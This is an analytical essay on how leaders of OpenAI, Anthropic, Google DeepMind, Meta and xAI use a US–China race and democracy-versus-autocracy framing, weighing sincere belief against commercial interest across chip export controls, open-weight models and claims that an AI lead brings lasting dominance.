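# How Frontier AI Executives Invoke China and Democracy, and What It Shows About Their Motives

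## The claim, the companies and how motive can be inferred

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leaders of five of the companies that build them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have often argued that the United States and its democratic allies must stay ahead of China in AI. They usually pair this argument with a request, such as tighter limits on chip sales, faster permits for data centers or fewer state laws on AI. Critics suspect that the executives wanted these policies first and then used China to justify them. The executives may also believe what they say, and both explanations can be true.

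Speakers make this case in two ways. The race framing presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The democracy-versus-autocracy framing presents it as a contest between political systems, in which whichever system leads decides whose values AI serves. Speakers often treat the two as one argument, but a country can compete for market share without taking a position on democracy.

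### Five companies and what they sell

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, sells ChatGPT subscriptions to the public and model access to businesses and software developers. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers and led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and earns its money mainly from businesses. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Pressure from outside shareholders is therefore a weaker explanation for what Amodei says than it would be at an ordinary company, though the founders still gain if the business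 does well.

Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, and also sells its Gemini models and rents out computing power. Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It has released many of its models as free downloads, so a rule against open release would affect it more than the others.

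Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX took it over in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including rent from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity. Musk therefore profits when these two rivals grow. "Lucrative government contracts" also helped to build SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

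### One argument, many conclusions

Stripped of its variations, the argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever has it first a lasting advantage.
2. China is close behind and is trying to lead.
3. A world in which an autocracy leads would be worse than one in which democracies do.
4. Therefore the United States should adopt policy X.

The meaning of X depends on the speaker. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea by a journalist who has also co-written a research paper on it, collects many versions. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI has cited China as a reason to build data centers faster, put more AI into government offices and loosen copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has cited China in opposing "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws". Alexandr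 Wang, who was then running the Pentagon contractor Scale AI and later joined Meta, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into war-fighting fastest wins. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train on, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Amodei and Nvidia can cite the same contest with China to ask for opposite things because they mean different things by winning. In the version that took hold in the Biden administration, winning meant being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Officials and their advisers said that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and dominate for good. One way this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share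 of the work of building their successors, so that a small lead keeps growing. If that is right, a few months matter enormously and denying China chips makes sense.

Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the premise. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." On that view, selling a chip to a Chinese customer can count as a gain. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim that the lead will last. Without that claim, coming second means losing market share and some military edge, which are serious but familiar losses.

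The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. A democracy's lead is not the same as a private company's lead, so the argument needs a reason to think that strengthening OpenAI or Meta also strengthens voters' control over AI. Speakers often omit that reason.

### From China's 2017 plan to the 2022 chip rules

The race framing is older than ChatGPT. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national AI plan with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), published by a Stanford project, gives the 2030 goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan discussed seizing a first-mover advantage and strengthening national defense, but it gave at least as much space to industry, hospitals and an aging population. It also acknowledged that China still lagged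 developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan is therefore good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but poor evidence that it was rushing to build a single decisive system.

American companies took up the theme at once. OpenAI pitched it to intelligence officials in 2017, and Zuckerberg to the Senate in 2018. Much of the early use was defensive. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, documents how they used it to oppose antitrust law. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, answered worries about the company's size by saying that Chinese technology companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon published a paper on the national security dangers of four competition bills, and twelve former security officials followed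 with a similar letter. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was getting tougher on its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened the argument.

The framing gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body set up by Congress. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and wrote that America must win the AI competition that was intensifying its rivalry with China. They added that it was "also a values competition", and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.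 The letter thus framed AI as both a race with China and a contest of values, two years before most of the statements by today's AI executives. It also called for $40 billion for AI research as "a modest down payment", perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and hundreds of billions in federal spending to come.

On October 7, 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explained the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The Bureau also tied the rules to a wider aim. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted,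 Bureau officials quoted Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". AI executives did not invent this policy, and it was already in place when several of them began to argue for it.

Other networks did help shape it. Transformer traces some of the ideas to think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, and notes the foundation's close links with Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

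### How export controls work

An American company that wants to send a sensitive product abroad may need a license from the Bureau. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes controls on listed technologies from controls based on the buyer or the intended use. Advanced chips are on the technology list. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is on the Entity List, the best-known list of buyers. Another rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese plant from making chips for Huawei.

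The outcome then depends largely on the standard officials use to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to approve it, which exporters regard as close to a ban. A sale has a real chance under case-by-case review. Changing one phrase in the regulations can therefore open or close a market worth billions of dollars.

Companies also design around the limits. After the 2022 rules restricted two of Nvidia's best chips, Nvidia made versions for China that transferred data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used one of these versions for its language model. The Bureau rewrote the thresholds in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip to stay below them.

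The policy has since alternately loosened and tightened. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia sell that later chip, the H20, in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it moved the more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review and put a 25% tariff on such chips as they pass through the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the legality of this arrangement is open to dispute. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that a Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China.

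One gap stayed open longer. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that a Chinese company that could not buy a top chip could still rent time on one in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau issued a rule against such rentals. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

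Chip designers lose customers under export controls, but a company that trains models loses little directly because it buys chips, and it benefits when Chinese competitors are short of them. When an AI company asks for export controls, its beliefs and its commercial interests may both favor them, and the request alone isn't enough to tell which motivated it.

### Candidate motives

Five motives could lie behind the argument. The speaker may believe that a Chinese lead would endanger free countries. He may want profit, since customers and investors pay more for a technology on which the fate of nations depends. He may want lighter regulation, which is easier to win if rules seem to help China. He may want government money, through contracts, subsidies or cheap energy. Finally, he may want prestige, since running a laboratory that protects the free world is more prestigious than selling software.

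Several of these can be true at once, and a person usually doesn't have to choose between them. Someone convinced that AI will determine the course of the century is unusually likely to start an AI company, which then gives them a financial stake in that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. The fund is as consistent with sincere belief as with cynicism. People can also gradually come to believe what benefits them financially, without any dishonesty.

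Motive is also hard to infer because invoking China is effective. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Someone whose real concern is safety or the electricity grid therefore has reason to use the same language.

### Four tests

A statement is evidence of belief only to the extent that a believer is more likely to make it than a non-believer. If nine in ten believers would give a speech, and so would nine in ten executives who merely need permits for a data center, we can't use the speech to distinguish between them. The four questions below, illustrated with invented examples, help find evidence that we can use.

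*Does the requested policy follow from the claim?* Suppose a laboratory warns that Chinese spies could steal its models, then asks for a tax credit on new buildings. The credit would do nothing to prevent theft, which suggests that the laboratory is using the threat to sell the request. But trade associations and lobbyists combine unrelated causes, so a sincere executive may sign a list of requests that don't all follow from the claim. A match also proves little about motive, because a policy can follow from the claim and still enrich the company.

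A message that changes with the audience can be evidence of motive. If an executive tells senators that China is six months behind, and tells investors the same week that no competitor will come close for years, the two statements cannot both be his honest estimate. Real cases are rarely this clear, because different audiences ask about different things and lawyers write much of what investors read. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He thinks the company wants to sound as much like a normal one as possible. This change of emphasis for a new audience, on a subject related to China, could reflect a change of heart, legal drafting or a wish to sell shares. Consistency is also ambiguous, because an executive with a sales pitch may repeat it to every audience whether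 or not he believes it.

One test of motive is whether a company's message changes when its interests change. If an AI laboratory campaigned against chip sales to China, bought a chip designer with Chinese customers, and was praising engagement with China within a year, the timing would suggest self-interest. The evidence would be weaker if relations between the two governments had improved in the same year, because that could also explain the change. Checking whether people with nothing to gain also changed their minds would help separate the two explanations.

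*Does the speaker give something up to act on the claim?* Economists call such an act a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If capable people find a degree easier to earn, having one sets them apart. The signal works only when the act is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

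Suppose a laboratory can earn $500 million from a customer with ties to the Chinese military, and refusing would bring it $300 million worth of goodwill in Washington. An executive who cares only about money takes the contract. One who would also give up $250 million to keep the technology out of that customer's hands refuses, because the two reasons for refusing add up to $550 million, so an observer can tell them apart by the refusal. If the goodwill were worth $600 million, both would refuse, and the observer could not tell which kind of executive had done so. This reasoning is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can often estimate the value of the contract but seldom the value of the goodwill.

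The test of whether executives sacrifice anything for their stated beliefs is also lopsided. A real sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. Executives who sincerely think democracies need their laboratory to be ahead have a reason to take the money, build faster and resist any rule that slows them down, and executives without that belief would do the same.

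## What the leaders argue in signed essays and posts

Of the five leaders, Amodei has written by far the most about why democracies should lead in AI. He made the case in four essays on his personal website between October 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic published a paper on the same theme in May 2026. Altman made his case in a newspaper article, Hassabis in a blog post he signed with a colleague, and Zuckerberg in an open letter. Musk has mostly argued in interviews and posts on X. Because Amodei has written more, contradictions are easier to find in his argument than in his rivals'.

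### How Amodei's argument grew

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly described the good that AI could do, from curing diseases to making poor countries richer. He expected the technology itself to push toward these benefits. He was less hopeful about democracy, because he thought AI would be very good at the surveillance and propaganda that autocrats depend on, and he saw no strong reason to think it would favor free countries.

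Amodei therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a term he took from the title of a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of AI hardware, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary lead would give the coalition military superiority (the stick), and it could offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than continuing it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

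That passage speaks only of "adversaries". Three months later Amodei was specific. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, and Nvidia's shares had fallen about 17%. If a Chinese company could come close to American models at lower cost, export controls seemed not to be working. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that they mattered more than ever. His reasoning had five steps:

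1. When training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on smarter models, so total spending keeps rising.
2. AI that is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. American companies will have those chips. China will have them only if export controls fail.
4. If both countries have such AI, China may pull ahead, because it can direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base.
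5. If only the United States and its allies have it, their lead may last, because AI can help to build better AI.

He also answered the objection that China would smuggle the chips it needed. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth.

By January 2026, Amodei was describing his fears in much more detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that today's dictatorships are limited by what people are willing to carry out, and that AI could remove that limit. He worried about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that interprets everyone's communications, propaganda that adapts to each person over years, and an AI strategist he called a "virtual Bismarck". A government with these tools might be impossible to overthrow, and might also rule the world if no other country had comparable AI.

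He then ranked the actors that worried him. He put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI came second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centers. AI companies came fourth, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to write.

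That May, Anthropic turned these fears into a policy program in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it does nothing, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing gets more out of them by putting them to use faster. Anthropic also argues that if the two countries are level, companies will feel pressure to skip safety tests before a release and governments will be reluctant to regulate, a reason for wanting a lead that has little to do with autocracy.

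The two futures differ in almost every respect. Anthropic does not describe one in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or one in which China reacts aggressively to falling behind. The paper is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wants than of whether the controls would bring it about.

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei set conditions for joining the coalition he had proposed in 2024. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would join. He now thought AI smarter than almost everyone was likely if progress continued for another year or two, slightly later than the 2026 or 2027 he had forecast in January 2025.

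### What he would deny China

The short list of things Amodei wants to withhold from China has hardly changed. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies should not sell the CCP chips, chipmaking tools or data centers, and called this perhaps the most important single action available. He rejected David Sacks's definition of winning as the spread of American technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

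Anthropic's 2026 paper also addresses access to American models. The company wants the government to punish distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, getting much of the benefit of American research without paying for it.

In a footnote to his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that China should share in AI's benefits to science, medicine and quality of life, and that the aim was only to keep it from gaining military dominance. He also wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, although it thinks they will go best when America has a large lead. Amodei is generally skeptical of international agreements on AI, but he sees some chance of one on biological weapons, since dictatorships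 don't want bioterrorism either.

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the ban. People can use the same chips to design a drug or a drone, so a country without them can only receive AI's benefits as finished products or services from others. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, raised this tension with Amodei in an early 2025 interview. His distinction between medical benefits and military power makes sense as an aim, but nobody has shown how a chip ban could separate them.

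A chip ban would also benefit Anthropic, as it would any American company that trains models, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its product even more directly. But both policies follow from what Amodei says he fears, unlike some of the requests that other companies justify by citing China. He also argues that the ban would be right even if powerful AI were much further off, because China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells it. So if powerful AI arrives later than he forecasts, that would not be a reason for him to change his policy.

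### His limits on democratic governments

Speakers often don't explain how a company's lead in AI would give voters control over the technology, but Amodei seriously tries to. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic enemies. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda always illegitimate. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions, with great caution, because both are useful for defending a country such as Ukraine. His main worry about them is that a handful of people with their "fingers on the button" could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

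Five months later he proposed laws, including a ban by Congress on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Abroad, he wanted courts and senior officers to oversee the use of such weapons, along with whoever gives the orders. He would bar the government from buying personal data from companies and analyzing it in bulk, and would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action from the state access to AI at least as good as the state's. He also argued that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and called for a law letting the government block the release of a dangerous model after independent testing.

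Critics suspect self-interest behind these limits. The AI news site The Decoder noted that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the American immigration agency track migrants. Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", which Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains as using fear to win strict rules that Anthropic could easily meet but start-ups and open-model developers could not.

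The details of the policies Amodei and Anthropic support count against the part of that charge about start-ups. Amodei points out that the California and New York transparency laws Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and his testing proposal covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The part about open models is harder to dismiss. A developer that lets anyone download its best model can't recall it if a regulator later finds it dangerous, so mandatory testing would be riskier for Meta than for Anthropic.

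### Altman's two meanings of democratic AI

In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, three months before Amodei's first essay, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies will spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to strengthen and extend their power. Ma (2024) reported on the article for Fortune in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Two years later, Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, described this choice as central to Altman's position.

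In the article, Altman asked for better security for AI companies, many more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set standards. He also thought America should keep talking to China. The request for data centers and power fits OpenAI's business most closely, since a shortage of computing power limits what it can sell. The request does follow from the claim, because a country that wants to lead needs somewhere to train and run its models, but it would be just as useful to OpenAI if China had no AI industry.

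He said much less than Amodei about how an autocracy would use a lead in AI to gain power over others, and he set no comparable limits on what democratic governments might do with AI. A newspaper article leaves little room for either, but the brevity still matters because an argument with fewer steps is harder to prove wrong.

By July 2026 Altman was using the word "democratic" differently. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. Washington was considering restrictions on such models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Altman opposed the restrictions. According to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that societies which give up freedom for security always suffer for it later, and said OpenAI's basic goal was to put the technology in citizens'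 hands. The word had meant AI built by democracies in 2024, but now it meant AI that ordinary people can use as they like, and the threat to it included a single cautious company in San Francisco.

The two meanings can conflict. For example, a Chinese open model running on an American's laptop is democratic in the later sense but not in the 2024 sense. The later sense suits OpenAI well because the company earns its money by selling AI to a mass public and has released open models. It is especially useful against a rival that sells mainly to businesses and releases no open models.

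OpenAI's public positions also varied. Dean Ball, whom the company had recently hired as its head of strategic futures, called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", Dellinger reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026). Ball added that he might accept the risk from a model at Kimi K3's level. On July 29, Altman told reporters in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In August, he objected that Amodei's approach to regulation would give up liberty for safety, SiliconANGLE reported. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to be on both sides of the divide.

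A policy of strict rules for the few most powerful models and freedom for the rest would make these statements consistent. Altman explicitly took this position in an interview with Politico that October. He opposed licenses for models a generation or two behind the best, even if some bad things happened as a result, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. The position is also convenient for a company that wants a large market for ordinary AI and a reputation for caution about the most powerful kind.

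### Google, Meta and Musk

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed a post on the company's blog in February 2025. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also wrote that companies and governments with those values should work together on goals that include national security. They did not name China, discuss chips or say what would happen if democracies fell behind.

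The post accompanied a change in Google's AI principles. Since 2018 the company had promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, and it now dropped that promise. Google appealed to democracy to justify something it wanted to be free to do, and asked the government for nothing. Hassabis may well believe that democracies need capable armed forces, a common view that Amodei shares, but Google also competes for defense contracts. Amodei accepts military uses too, but he tells readers where he would stop, while Google replaced a specific limit with a general commitment to human rights and international law.

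In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg uses China to defend open models. He rejects the argument that America should keep its best models closed to deny them to China. He says this wouldn't work because a model fits on a small drive, China is good at espionage, and most technology companies can't stop a determined spy. He concludes that closing the models would deprive American universities and small companies of access while China still had it. He thinks America would do better to build an open system that others adopt, and to help its government and allies use each advance first.

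This reasoning depends on how easy models are to steal. Openness gives away little if spies can take any model they want, but if good security can stop them, an open model gives every competitor, including the Chinese military, technology they couldn't have stolen. Amodei also worries about theft, and he wants to require strong security from companies that build advanced models. Zuckerberg's view that most companies can't manage this may have been right in 2024, but it is at least as much a reason to improve security as to abandon secrecy.

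Zuckerberg is frank about Meta's interests in his letter. He wrote that Meta doesn't live by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. He also complained about Apple's power over Meta's phone apps and wanted to avoid depending on another company's AI in the same way. He gives these commercial reasons first and brings in China later, to answer an objection. In July 2026, according to Axios, he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments, which is close to Altman's later meaning of democratic AI.

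Musk talks more about electricity than political systems. In a January 2026 podcast interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he predicted that on current trends China would far exceed everyone else in AI computing power because it is adding electricity generation so quickly. When SpaceX took over xAI a month later, he justified the deal by the need to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. He frames AI as a race but says little about democracy versus autocracy, and this framing favors SpaceX, which launches rockets. Musk also has an unusual reason to avoid offending Beijing, since Tesla, another company he runs, makes a large share of its cars in Shanghai.

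### Chips and open models

The leaders agree that America should stay ahead, and disagree about two of the most important decisions that would follow.

The leaders disagree more sharply over chips. Amodei wants a complete ban on sales to China. In 2024 Altman asked only that Washington make its export rules clear. By October 2026, Huxiu reports, he openly doubted export controls. He disliked a policy designed to benefit only Americans, and thought that controlling hardware shipments could not settle a long contest when models can travel over a network. His argument is fair for finished models but weaker for building new ones, since a copied model still needs chips to run and many more to improve. Hassabis takes no position on chip sales to China in his post, nor does Zuckerberg in his letter.

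Business interests explain only part of this disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain if their Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so if profit alone determined their positions, Altman should support the ban as strongly as Amodei does. Altman may be less keen because OpenAI wants to build and sell in many countries and would suffer from export rules that spread beyond China. Or the two men may really disagree about whether the lead will last.

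Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open models. Politis reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. Amodei published his own position instead. He opposed a ban on open models but wanted chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026).

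The letter is awkward for companies that had spent years warning about Chinese AI, since it asked Washington to leave Chinese models available too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies meant it. They had ordinary reasons to mean it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Meta had built its AI strategy on open models, and a rule aimed at Chinese open models could easily spread to American ones. These reasons don't show that the earlier warnings were insincere. But companies that thought any gain for Chinese AI was a grave danger to free countries would have found the letter much harder to sign.

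Amodei's position on open models suits his company's interests as well as Zuckerberg's suits Meta's. Each leader's version of the argument fits their business model, whether because their interests shaped their beliefs or because they built a company to match what they already believed. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they wanted a more cautious company, so at least some of his beliefs came before the business.

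### From a lead to domination

Most of the urgency in these texts comes from the claim that a lead in AI models could become lasting power over other countries. Biden's officials and advisers called this a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the possibility of such an advantage as a premise that needs its own defense, and notes that people who favor racing rarely use the term.

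Amodei comes closest to a defense in June 2026. He asks readers to imagine a virtual country of 100 million geniuses in a data center. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the geniuses are machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can build things on their own. Ten million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. Amodei writes that a nation facing them with AI three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

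The lead Amodei describes in his comparison is at least a year longer than the one his company hopes for. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated the current American lead at several months or more, and thought good policy might extend it to between 12 and 24 months. Amodei also concedes that denying China chips can't delay it by more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own.

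Faster progress could partly make up the difference. Suppose American models are 18 months ahead and some useful measure of ability doubles every six months. The gap is three doublings, so the American models are eight times better. If AI begins to speed up its own development and ability doubles every three months in both countries, the same 18 months contains six doublings, and the gap is 64-fold. But China still reaches each level 18 months after America does. For the lead to become permanent, America must either keep improving faster than China, which depends on how recursive self-improvement turns out, or use those 18 months to stop China from catching up. That would mean deciding to coerce another nuclear power, and Amodei says little about what it would involve.

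Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, pressed this point in September 2026 in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He was answering a later Amodei essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but most of his objection applies to the earlier ones too. He accepts that America needs strong AI and can't stop while China continues, but not that leading in models means dominating. A country can be ahead in mathematics and behind in robots, factories or the use of AI in hospitals and schools. Someone still has to find the minerals for a drone, make its parts, generate the power and train the soldiers. He argues that a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as an ability to attack power grids that the other side can't detect or repair, and that without such a gap the argument is "an incomplete link chain".

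The best reply to Bauschard in Amodei's own texts is his January 2025 argument that equal AI would not mean equal power, because China has the industrial base and could concentrate on military uses. If manufacturing matters as much as Bauschard thinks, a China with equally good models would be stronger than America, and America would need better models just to keep the balance. This is a good reason to fear parity, but it doesn't support the more ambitious claim that an American lead would last, since America would still have fewer factories.

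Amodei's second reply is that drones can fight drones, and cyberdefense can improve alongside cyberattack, only if the defender has comparable AI. He argues that a follower might not stay close because recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull away. He calls this only a risk, and whether it happens is an empirical question.

His first essay gives a reason to doubt it. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei agreed that AI would probably help build better AI, but expected the effect to be smaller than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing gains. He thought AI would keep getting smarter quickly, and that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what it could do. He was discussing the speed of science, where experiments take time however clever the scientist is. Armies and factories face the same kind of limit, so his reasoning supports Bauschard. He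 may have changed his mind as AI began to write most of the code at his company. If so, the later essays should explain why the limits he described in 2024 matter less for military power than for medicine.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination, since a country that is losing badly can threaten to use them. Amodei replies that AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch, or that a country might be taken over through propaganda, with no clear moment to retaliate. He doesn't claim that any of this is likely, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it's impossible. Leaders in Beijing could reason the same way about an American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought America was about to gain a lasting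 advantage. Anthropic, however, expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. Amodei concedes in a footnote that disagreement about whether deterrence still works could make nuclear conflict more likely, but he doesn't apply the point to the lead he recommends.

His most durable argument is that even if several powers have strong AI and none can conquer the others, each could still repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never free themselves. Bauschard's points about factories and supply chains don't affect this argument, because a government can watch its citizens without out-producing America. But an American lead would not by itself protect anyone in China from such repression. Denying China chips might delay the worst forms of surveillance for a few years, but under the entente strategy, the democracies would then have to persuade or pressure Beijing to change.

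Other critics reject the strategy for different reasons. The physicist Tegmark, replying to Amodei and RAND in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that it would harm American security whatever one thinks of China, because nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build. Bauschard similarly objects that Amodei fears AI may escape human control yet assumes it will obey the Chinese government. Amodei answers that a lead gives democracies a buffer, which they can "spend" on building more carefully. That works only if companies within democracies do slow down, which he thinks would need common rules. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage permanently. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further, accusing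 the company and Amodei of "an unfounded confidence in asserted opinions not based in fact". This is too harsh on Anthropic's writing about smuggling and chips, which cites prosecutions, press investigations and published estimates. It is a fairer criticism of Amodei's argument that a lead could turn into domination, which he supports with analogies and possibilities.

Anthropic has moved away from the simplest version of the idea. In a 2026 paper, it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it describes a continuing contest instead. But in the same paper it writes of an opportunity to lock in a lead and says that an advantage in chips grows into a durable lead in AI. If neither side can win for good, a year's lead is still worth having, but the case for taking large risks to gain it is weaker.

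### What a signed text can show

An executive has time to think when writing a long essay and can't easily disown it after signing it. Some of what Amodei wrote is hard to explain as salesmanship. He lists AI companies among the main threats to freedom, includes a footnote that weakens his own case for urgency, and says that democracies, which include his customers, might turn the technology on their own people. A purely commercial writer would probably have left these passages out. They don't prove that he believes everything else he wrote, but they are more likely to come from someone working out what he thinks than from someone who only wants a policy.

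Amodei's public disagreements with the government may also have hurt him less than they appear to. He writes that many people advised Anthropic to stop contradicting the government on regulation and export controls, in case officials punished it, and that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it ignored them. He meant this to encourage other companies, but it also suggests that candor, or a reputation for it, didn't stop Anthropic from doing very well as a business.

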